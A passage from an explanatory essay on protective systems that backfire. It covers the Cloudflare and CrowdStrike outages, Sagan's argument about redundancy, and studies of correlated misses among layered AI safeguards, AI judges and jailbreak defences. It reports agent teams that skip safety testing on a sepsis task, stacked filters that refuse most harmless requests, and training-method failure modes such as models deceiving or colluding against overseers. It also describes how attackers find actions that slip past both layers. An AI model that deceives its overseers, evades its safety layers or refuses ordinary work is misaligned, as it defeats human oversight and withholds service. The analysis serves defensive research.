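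The Internet's defenses are harder to transfer to AI systems. Origin validation works because each address block has a holder who can sign a record confirming that they hold it. An AI developer could use signatures to confirm who sent an instruction, but no registry can establish whether a question about viruses is harmful. BGP is also an open standard, and public collectors have recorded its announcements for many years. These records allowed Virtualizor to reconstruct the August hijack in ten-minute steps, and they allow outsiders to compare the incidents of 2008 and 2026. The messages inside a commercial AI stack are private, so outsiders depend largely on what the developer chooses to report.

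Control over an AI stack is also much more concentrated than control over the Internet. Thousands of independent operators run the Internet, which makes repairs slow. Network operators were already discussing signed certificates for addresses in 2008, and many still do not check them. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier less than three weeks after suspending it. But independent operators can also contain one another's mistakes. When three networks failed to block Rcom's false routes from leaving India, most international carriers still rejected them. When one company runs every layer, a bad update can reach all its users at once. Outages at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, have shown that Internet companies that centralize protection run the same risk.

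## Protective systems that caused the failures

Between July 2024 and December 2025, three changes to protective systems caused large outages with no attacker involved. Two began at Cloudflare and one at CrowdStrike, which sells software that monitors individual computers for signs of attack. Both companies published detailed reports, so outsiders can follow each failure from cause to repair.

### The bot detector of November 18

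Cloudflare passes its customers' web traffic through a program called a proxy. One part of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers can block requests with bad scores. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

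On November 18, 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file, as part of an effort to improve security and reliability. The change made a second set of tables visible, and the query that builds the file did not specify which set to use, so the file doubled in size (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 features, but the new version exceeded the proxy's limit of 200, which Cloudflare had set partly to control memory use.

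Cloudflare was running two versions of the proxy. The newer one could not handle an oversized file, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore turned away many human visitors, while customers who ignored the scores noticed nothing.

The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' machines, happened to go down at the same time, and engineers suspected an attack. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had restored an old file and most traffic was flowing. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, but the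 timeline in the first report shows about three hours.

The outage also disabled Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that keeps bots out of login pages. Cloudflare uses it on its own login page, so most customers could not log in to change their settings. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions for affected companies, including whether employees had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services to get around the outage. Any employees who did this gave up other protections because one had failed.

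Cloudflare's Bot Management module stopped traffic that would have gone through if the module had been off. Cloudflare accepts that the module should have failed open, even though bot detection would have been worse.

### The kill switch of December 5

Two and a half weeks later, Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its firewall searches requests for attack code and could hold 128 kilobytes of each request for inspection. Engineers began raising this limit to 1 megabyte, using a system that rolls out changes gradually. According to Cloudflare's report on this second outage (Cloudflare, 2025), an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. The engineers didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off.

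Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. The company had used it successfully before, and the engineers followed the standard procedure, but nobody had applied it to a rule that starts another set of rules. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced and returned an error because there were none. This bug had been in the older proxy's code for years, but was not in the newer proxy.

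The kill switch takes effect across the whole network within seconds. By 08:48 UTC, a minute after the change, sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic were returning errors. Engineers declared an incident at 08:50, reversed the change at 09:11 and restored service by 09:12, about 25 minutes after the outage began.

An ordinary programming error caused the December 5 Cloudflare outage, but the outage also counts as misdirected protection, since the harm began when engineers used a safety control and ended when they reversed it. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) observes that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail. It also points out that doing nothing carries a risk. If Cloudflare had left the firewall alone, attackers could have exploited the React vulnerability on more of its customers' sites.

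### CrowdStrike's missing value

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs inside the core of Windows, so it can observe and block attacks as they happen, but an error there can crash the computer. The company tests new versions of the sensor extensively before shipping them. It also sends small files of detection rules so that the sensor can recognize new attacks without a new version.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure of July 19, 2024 to one of these files. In February of that year, the company had introduced a type of rule that could compare 21 values describing how programs communicate. The sensor supplied only 20. Several checks could have revealed the mismatch:

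- The tool that built the sensor did not compare the two numbers.
- The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.
- A stress test passed for a similar reason, as did the first rules that CrowdStrike released to customers.
- The validator, a program that checks each rule file before release, worked from the same definition that wrongly promised 21 values.

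According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the July update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. One of its rules used a 21st field, which caused the sensor to read past the end of its list of input values and crash Windows.

CrowdStrike did not release content configuration updates in stages. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that Linux and macOS computers kept working because they do not use the file. Withdrawing it protected machines that had not yet received it but did not restore those that had already crashed. By July 29, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

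The sensor's failure was a case of misdirected protection, while the checks before release failed from a common cause. Kroll and colleagues warn that engineers often multiply the small failure probabilities of separate components and then ignore the tiny result. That calculation assumes the components fail independently, and CrowdStrike's checks were far from independent. The tests all used wildcards, and the validator relied on the faulty definition, so this error was certain to get through.

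### Fast updates as a shared weakness

In all three cases, a company had built a fast route for changes to its protective systems, with fewer checks than for its ordinary software. Cloudflare released new software to its own employees first and then to growing shares of its customers, but it sent configuration changes to hundreds of cities within seconds. This speed helps against new attacks, but it also means a faulty file can reach everyone before anyone notices the fault.

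The pattern resembles highly optimized tolerance, because preparing for an expected hazard made the systems more sensitive to errors in their own updates. The pattern is weaker evidence that the tradeoff is unavoidable. Cloudflare concedes that near-instant changes are rarely necessary, and its *Code Orange* (2026) reports that it had made most of its internal configuration changes gradual by May 2026. If slower updates reduce protection only slightly, the original design could have been made more reliable without giving up much protection. Both Cloudflare outages also involved code written on the assumption that its input would always be valid, a flaw programmers can correct without weakening the defense against attackers.

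Work on resilience can cause failures. In February 2026, as part of a program to improve resilience, Cloudflare automated the removal of address blocks that customers no longer wanted it to announce. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that a faulty request returned every customer's blocks instead of only those due for removal. Because the software worked through the list gradually, an engineer was able to stop it after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Some customers' services became unreachable, and Cloudflare restored the last blocks about five hours after the first withdrawals.

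Access controls also slowed the repairs in November and December by keeping some of Cloudflare's engineers from the tools they needed. The controls worked as intended. Limiting who can change the network protects it well on an ordinary day but prolongs the harm during an outage.

### Sagan's argument about redundancy

After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. He described three ways extra protection can backfire.

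The first is a common-mode error, another name for a common-cause failure. Sagan illustrates it with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy them. Suppose each of $n$ engines fails with probability $p$, and a share $c$ of failures destroys the whole aircraft. If the engines otherwise fail independently, and any one of them can keep the plane flying, the probability of losing the aircraft is

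$$P = 1-(1-cp)^n + \big((1-c)p\big)^n.$$

The first part, $1-(1-cp)^n$, is the probability that at least one engine fails destructively. The last term is the probability that every engine stops without destroying anything. The table uses $p = 10\%$, which is far too high for a real engine but makes the effect easy to see. In Sagan's example, 40% of failures are destructive.

| Engines | No destructive failures | 1% destructive | 40% destructive |
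|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.40% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.41% | 15.1% |

If 40% of engine failures are destructive, two engines are the safest choice and three are less safe than one. Even if only 1% are destructive, a fourth engine brings no benefit. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave its 777 two engines instead of three or more.

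AI filters can create a similar problem. If a service fails closed, blocking all requests whenever any filter breaks, each added filter makes an outage more likely, even though it also reduces the number of harmful requests that get through. Unlike in the engine example, outages and attacks are different kinds of harm, so a developer has to decide how many hours of outage to accept to prevent one attack.

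Complexity makes common-mode errors hard to predict, because parts designed to be independent may still affect one another. In 1989, a DC-10 airliner lost all three of its separate hydraulic systems when debris from a failed engine cut their lines, which ran close together in the tail.

Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people put in less effort because they expect others to make up for it. Mechanical backups can't do this, so engineers usually leave it out when they calculate redundancy. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan uses it to explain the decision to launch the Challenger space shuttle in 1986. The shuttle's booster joints had two rubber seals, and the cold had made both less resilient. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters withdrew their support for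 a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributes the decision to engineering rules and habits that had gradually made dangerous operations seem acceptable.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, agreed that guards affect one another but questioned how much. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers everyone's individual chance by 15 percentage points. If one successful guard is enough, two guards stop 84% of attacks, five stop only 56%, and six stop none. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) changes one assumption: each added guard multiplies everyone's chance by 0.85. Five guards then stop about 92% of attacks, and that share falls only slowly as more guards are added. With a multiplier of 0.95, the share quickly approaches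 100%.

No public data could show which model was right. Bunn also listed reasons why each guard might perform better in a larger force. For example, some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security system based on Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-mode errors made the system backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the backfiring worse, while overcompensation did not cause backfiring. Because the simulation starts from Sagan's hypotheses, it tests whether these mechanisms could make a system backfire but does not measure how often they do.

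### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

Some of the missing data now exists for AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same programming tasks. In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts for eight coders, which could not message one another. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

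In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between these targets because no program could meet both. The test set contained 28 cases among 100 patients, treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so catching the required 27 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

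Teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for the two weakest models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. An operator could not have predicted a team's behavior from tests of a single agent or from the same team's results on another task.

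To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix the problem. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for these three behaviors reduced the gap to 4 points, so they accounted for 84% of it. On the news task they accounted for 16%, which was not statistically significant.

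Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. A coder in a team tended to stay within its assigned part, even when it saw a problem it would have fixed if working alone. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the difference between teams and single agents is causal. The 84% figure is less certain because they only observed the testing and fixing, and agents that tested more may also have differed in other ways.

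They then tried several remedies. Neither adding reviewers, even with instructions to focus on safety, nor telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system reliably closed the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the teams' sepsis score by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points, which put the teams slightly above single agents. On the news task, the safety lead alone barely helped, but the lead and the specification together closed about two thirds of the gap.

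These results only partly fit Sagan's idea of shirking. His guards all protect the same site, whereas each coder had its own part of the program, and staying within that part is often what a user wants. The main comparison therefore shows the risk of dividing a task so that nobody is responsible for its safety. Adding reviewers is closer to redundancy, and those results suggest that more checking can do little while responsibility is unclear. The study covers only Claude models and a few kinds of task. In a third test, on writing consulting proposals, some models showed only small gaps.

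### What accident reports leave out

Outages caused by a protective layer are public, but the attacks it prevents usually go unreported. Suppose that in one year a firewall prevents 50 break-ins that would each have cost $1 million, and causes one outage that costs $20 million. The firewall saves a net $30 million, but anyone who reads only accident reports will see just the $20 million loss.

The three outages are also a selected sample, because Cloudflare and CrowdStrike investigated them thoroughly for their size and don't publish a similar account of every successful update. CrowdStrike had already released several rules of the same type without trouble. By Cloudflare's account, no other outage since 2019 had stopped most of its core traffic. Three hours in six years is about 0.006% of the time, not counting smaller failures.

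Two outages in three weeks do not prove that Cloudflare was becoming less reliable. Surfing Complexity gives the example of a year with 12 plane crashes that happen independently and at random times. The probability of exactly one crash in each month is $12!/12^{12}$, or about 0.005%, so some clustering is almost certain even if the underlying risk hasn't changed.

Other industries have many protective layers and good safety records. Airliners carry backup engines, computers and hydraulic systems, and fewer than one airline flight in a million ends in a fatal crash. Nuclear plants have several cooling systems and thick containment buildings, and they cause far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal plants. These records are evidence against the claim that adding layers generally makes a system more dangerous, but they do not prove that each layer helps, because both industries also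 train their staff intensively and investigate accidents.

A good record can also mislead when a protection is used in a new setting. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 and told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

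### Measuring the net effect

To find out whether a protective system does more good than harm, researchers would have to compare the total harm with and without it, including harm from attacks and outages. A company could introduce a new layer for a randomly chosen half of its customers and follow both halves for several years.

Even that experiment would have weaknesses. A bad update affects every protected customer at once, so a million customers may provide only one observation of an outage. Attackers may also move from protected customers to unprotected ones, which would make the layer look more useful than it would be if everyone had it.

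No study appears to have made this comparison for products like Cloudflare's or CrowdStrike's. Bunn proposed a smaller version for nuclear sites, where mock attackers already test the guards using weapons like those in laser tag. Researchers could use these exercises to measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform, though guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual.

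The experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues come closest, because they randomly assigned extra checks and measured both safety and business results. But they scored each finished program on a test set, with no attackers and no risk of an outage. An AI developer who already compares results with a safety layer on and off could also deliberately break the layer to see how much of the service stops.

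## Whether AI safety layers fail independently

An extra safety layer helps only if it catches harmful cases that the other layers miss. Developers have mostly assumed that layers that work differently will miss different cases. Two studies from 2026 tested this assumption, one on layers that check AI agents' actions and one on layers that protect chat models from harmful requests.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

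Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which two layers both miss, provided that both judge the same inputs:

$$P_{12} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the layers' miss rates, and $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between their misses, with each harmful input scored 1 for a layer that misses it and 0 for a layer that catches it. If $\rho$ is 0, the joint miss rate is $p_1 p_2$, the product used in the usual argument for stacking layers. If $\rho$ is positive, a miss by one layer makes a miss by the other more likely.

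If two layers each miss 10% of harmful inputs, they jointly miss 1% when $\rho$ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. A weak correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are better. With $\rho = 0.1$, these two layers jointly miss 1.9%, about twice the product of their miss rates. Two layers that each miss 1% would jointly miss 0.11%, about 11 times the product.

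A low correlation does not guarantee that a layer is useful, because $\rho$ can reach 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. If one layer misses 1% of harmful inputs and the other misses 50%, $\rho$ cannot exceed about 0.10. At that value, the weaker layer also misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same question decades ago, when they hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several teams write each one separately. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a missile-defense program and told them not to discuss it. In a million random tests, 23 of the 27 programs failed less than once per thousand tests. But two or more programs failed together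 on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Students who had never met made the same mistakes, such as forgetting that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Five agent systems produced 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, computing the wrong kind of circle around three points.

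Combining programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible group of three vote on the answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Voting helped most against the errors of a few bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while no group failed more than 419 times. But voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

### Rules and AI judges

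*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five gates that check an agent's actions before they run. The test set had 1,119 labeled actions, including 560 that the gates should block. No attacker adapted to the gates during the test. One gate was a rule layer of 174 text patterns. The other four were AI judges, chat models that read each proposed action and chose to allow it, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

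| Pair of layers | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each of these judges missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions. One judge missed about half (29) of the 59 actions that the other missed, compared with about a tenth of all harmful actions. The rule layer missed 7 of the 59 actions that one judge missed, which is close to its overall miss rate. The correlation $\rho$ is about 0.43 between the two judges and about −0.02 between the rule layer and that judge.

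These figures count a request for human review as a catch, which is reasonable only if someone carries out the review. One judge asked for review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a person stops all of those actions and 9.8% if nobody does.

To compare stacks, Yang converts each joint miss rate $P$ into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g},$$

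where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate $g$, that would let through as much as the real stack. Two independent layers give $n = 2$. Two layers with equal miss rates that always fail together give $n = 1$, and unequal miss rates raise this minimum somewhat. The two judges in the table are worth 1.3 layers, and the rule layer and the judge are worth 2.1.

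If requests for review count as misses, any two judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four together to only 1.65. The rule layer with any one judge is equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. A fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, overlapped with the others about as much as they did with one another, so using judges from different companies did little to make them independent.

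A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% by the stricter count. But when the rule layer was combined with any three judges, the pack stopped no additional harmful actions, because the judges already caught the extra ones the pack caught. A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own but caught a few that three judges together had missed. A developer who tests layers one at a time could therefore improve one without making the stack any safer.

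Even an independent layer can be weak. The rule layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in the two collections its developers had used to tune or patch it. In a third collection, which covered unfamiliar material such as cloud accounts and databases, it missed 52.9%. A layer that misses half of all harmful actions lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently. The higher miss rate on the third collection does not by itself show that tuning made the rules worse on unfamiliar material.

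The dependence between judges' failures is the better supported of Yang's two main results. It appeared again when he reran three of the judges, two of them in earlier versions, even though one judge's misses fell from 95 to 21. The evidence that rules and judges fail independently is weaker, because it rests on a handful of cases that both missed and the data did not meet the criterion Yang had set in advance for establishing independence. More data would narrow the uncertainty but might never remove it. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

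The test cases are another limitation, because people and AI models wrote them for testing and they may be more clear-cut than real harmful actions. All three collections also came from the project that produced the rule layer. Yang also tested the layers on another team's collection of risky commands, and every layer missed most of them. On that collection, the failures of the rule layer and the judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Their failures may therefore overlap much more in some deployments than the main result suggests.

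### Seven safeguards around two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, using 100 harmful requests. The safeguards were a guard model (a separate AI classifier), two text filters, two probes, an added instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a method that compares how the model answers slightly altered copies of a request. Unlike Yang's test cases, the attacks adapted to the safeguard they faced.

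They point out that people use the word "diversity" for three different quantities:

- whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker tailors the wording to each one
- whether two safeguards miss the same input, which is what the formula for the joint miss rate needs
- how much gets through the assembled stack when the attacker targets all of it at once.

None of these measures can replace another. An attacker might find one wording of a request that passes a text filter and another that passes the guard model, while neither wording passes both. The two safeguards would then look alike by the first measure and complementary by the second.

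By the first measure, the correlations between safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so these safeguards did not fail independently. Two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model also had a correlation of 0.62, because the model answers some harmful requests more readily than others. No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded this baseline, since the largest excess was 0.026 and estimates of the baseline varied by 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond what the model's behavior explains.

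For the second measure, the researchers ran every safeguard on the same 800 inputs. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked a single input, so the model gave the same answers with either of them as with no protection. A correlation that high would normally mean that two safeguards have the same blind spots. Two other safeguards blocked very little. Researchers who measure correlation should therefore also run the inputs through the unprotected model, to find out which layers have any effect.

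When the attack targeted the whole stack, six safeguards without the guard model let through 57% of harmful requests. This was better than the 65% that the best of the six let through on its own, but worse than the 47% expected from the share of requests that got past all six in separate tests. On Llama-2, another small model from 2023, the stack let through 6.3% instead of the expected 1.3%. Combining results from separate tests therefore made both stacks look safer than they were.

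With the guard model included, the Vicuna stack let through about 2%, too little for a useful comparison with the prediction. The guard model did most of the blocking, letting through only 3% on its own. But it let through 19% against a second kind of attack, even though that attack made only a thirtieth as many attempts. Testing against only the first kind therefore made the strongest layer look far more reliable than it was.

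Researchers can measure whether layers fail together only if the layers fail fairly often. Small, weakly protected models meet that condition, but results from them may not apply to stronger systems. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, attacks on the unprotected model succeeded only about 15% of the time, and the baseline correlation varied too much to be useful. The best current stacks seldom fail in tests, so they would be hard to measure this way. The exact correlations for Vicuna probably don't apply to those stacks. The warning against adding up separate tests is more likely to apply, since it held for both models.

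### How false refusals add up

When any layer can block a request, two layers that block shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of harmless requests together block

$$Q = q_1 + q_2 - q_1q_2 - \rho_q\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)},$$

where $\rho_q$ is the correlation between their false refusals. Here correlation helps. Two layers that each block 10% of harmless requests together block 19% if they are independent, but only 10% if they always block the same ones. Ideally, two layers would catch different harmful requests but make their mistakes on the same harmless ones.

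Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals with 100 harmless requests to Vicuna:

| | Share of harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Strictest single safeguard | 39% |
| All seven, adding up the requests that each refused separately | 60% |
| All seven, if their refusals were independent | 81% |
| All seven, assembled and tested together | 83% |

The 60% is lower than the 81% because the safeguards often refused the same requests. Part of this overlap comes from Vicuna itself, which refused 8% even without safeguards. But combining the safeguards added more refusals than the overlap removed. The full stack refused 23 requests that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some safeguards change the request or instructions the model receives, so together they can cause refusals that none causes alone. In a second set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398 (99.5%), compared with the 90%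 predicted from separate tests.

These rates are much higher than a commercial product's users would tolerate. The first set was harmless counterparts to the harmful requests, and the second came from a benchmark designed to provoke false refusals. The safeguards had also been set for easier material. One probe blocked about 2% of ordinary instructions but 26% of the harmless counterparts. Testing the layers separately underestimated how often the full stack would refuse harmless requests, which matters for other stacks too.

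Layers can also interfere with one another through ordinary software errors. *The Price of Safety* (2026) reports that wrapping four defenses around an AI agent's memory left one of them unable to reach the stored memories, so it failed on every question. The error was caught because the program crashed, and it was fixed before measurements were taken. If the defense had failed silently, its output could have been mistaken for a valid result.

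### Shared mechanism or shared difficulty

Layers may fail together because they work in similar ways and have the same blind spots. But as Yang notes, differences in difficulty between cases are enough to make layers fail together, even if nothing else connects them. Suppose 10% of harmful actions are hard to recognize. Each of two layers misses 73% of the hard ones and 3% of the rest, which comes to 10% overall. Even if the layers are independent within each group, they jointly miss

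$$0.1 \times 0.73^2 + 0.9 \times 0.03^2 = 0.054,$$

or 5.4%, close to what Yang measured for two judges.

The best design depends on which explanation is right. If AI judges share a blind spot, a layer that works differently could catch what they miss. If every kind of layer misclassifies some harmful actions as harmless, adding another kind will help much less.

Estimates of the share of correlated failures that difficulty explains vary widely. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how readily the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation between safeguards, excluding the guard model, fell by 71% on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the judges' extra joint misses to difficulty, depending on which other layers he uses to measure difficulty and how he counts requests for review.

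Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a much smaller share. He asked nine AI models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, a test of language understanding and not of safety. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, their votes carry about as much information as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. With $k = 9$ and $\bar\rho = 0.391$, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could raise it above about 2.6. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single model's 71.8% and far below the 94% or so expected from independent judges. Difficulty explained only about 7% of this shortfall.

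The estimates differ partly because the researchers measured difficulty differently. Kohli called an item difficult if 100 people disagreed about the answer. Yang called an action difficult if other layers missed it. A blind spot that all AI judges share but people lack would count as difficulty by Yang's measure but not by Kohli's. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment with the same ambiguity, in which 14 capable AI systems made their errors on the same 141 situations. Those situations may be hard for any system, or the 14 systems may have picked up similar flaws in training.

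Yang's rule layer caught most of the actions that an AI judge missed, so those actions were evidently not hard for every kind of layer. This is some evidence of a weakness specific to AI judges, but the weakness has not been identified. Yang tested whether disguised commands fool several judges at once and found that two judges missed disguised commands together less often than plain ones, though he had few such cases. On the other team's collection, difficulty explained most of the overlap between rules and judges. The experiments clearly show that AI layers of the same kind fail together, but they don't establish why.

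### Failures that training methods may share

Developers often combine several methods of safety training, and these can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai compared seven methods by reasoning about when each would fail, without running experiments. They considered seven conditions:

- **Cost**: developers are unwilling to accept the method's expense or the loss of performance.
- **Capability**: AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
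- **Deception**: models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- **Collusion**: AI systems cooperate to undermine the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment**: training on something narrow, such as insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.
- **Evaluation**: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalization**: good behavior learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

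The table follows their ratings and leaves out those they marked as uncertain.

| Method | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate the model's answers | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization |
| RLAIF | An AI model rates the answers using written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as RLAIF |
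| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust the model's internal activations | Deception, generalization |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not act | Cost |
| Iterated amplification | People divide hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do | Cost, generalization |

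RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, the three methods easiest to add to current models, have almost the same weaknesses. All three might fail, for example, if a model learned early in training to deceive its developers. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since poor generalization is the only weakness they share in the table. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice for the most capable models.

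Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their ratings are open to dispute. For instance, they rate iterated amplification in their table as having no problems with deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The ratings also don't include probabilities. Two methods could share five conditions that almost never arise, or a single one that arises often. The comparison is therefore useful for choosing what to test, but not for estimating $\rho$.

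### Correlation when an attacker is looking for gaps

A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a more basic objection in a comment on an article in the magazine Foom about Dung and Mai's work. The reader argued that correlation does not matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The article's author accepted the criticism as valid.

The objection is right about correlations measured on a fixed set of cases. Only 7 of 560 harmful actions got past both Yang's rule layer and his judge, but an attacker who finds one of those seven can use it repeatedly. Yang warns developers not to treat this result as protection against someone looking for actions that both layers miss. The objection is even stronger for a future AI system that understands its own safety layers and tries to defeat them.

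But some harm involves no such adversary. An agent may delete a database by mistake, and many attackers know little about the stack they face or have few attempts before someone closes their account. The joint miss rate on realistic inputs is the right measure for these cases.

Overlap also affects how hard an attacker has to work. Someone trying harmful actions at random from Yang's collection would need about 19 attempts on average to get past the two judges, but 80 to get past the rule layer and a judge. An attacker who learned from each failure would probably need fewer attempts in both cases. An attacker can't always combine two tricks that each defeat one layer, because a change that gets an action past the first layer may make it easier for the second to detect. If no harmful action gets past both layers, even a very clever attacker can't find one that does.

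Developers can measure how often such combined attacks succeed by letting testers attack the assembled stack, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did. They recommend reporting which attacker produced each result and assuming that a stronger attacker would find the layers less diverse.

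## Training and tuning against anticipated failures

Besides adding layers, developers can train existing ones on failures they expect or have seen. A layer trained this way may then miss fewer failures of other kinds, as many as before, or more. Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) predicts that it will miss more of them when resources are scarce. To test this, researchers have to compare a layer before and after training, because a high miss rate on unfamiliar material, like that of Yang's rule layer, may predate the training.

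### Classifiers that caught unfamiliar attacks

The best evidence that protection carries over comes from Anthropic's filters against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained these filters from a constitution, a written list of what users may and may not ask for. For chemical weapons, it forbids requests for help acquiring restricted chemicals but permits requests to explain high-school chemistry. A language model turned the rules into example requests and answers. The team then produced more examples by translating and rewording these and inserting them into known jailbreaks. One filter checks the request, and another scores the answer while the model writes it.

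The team tested the filters on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques it had kept out of this process. The guarded model blocked 95% of them, while the same model without filters blocked 14%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also made the model 23.7% more expensive to run.

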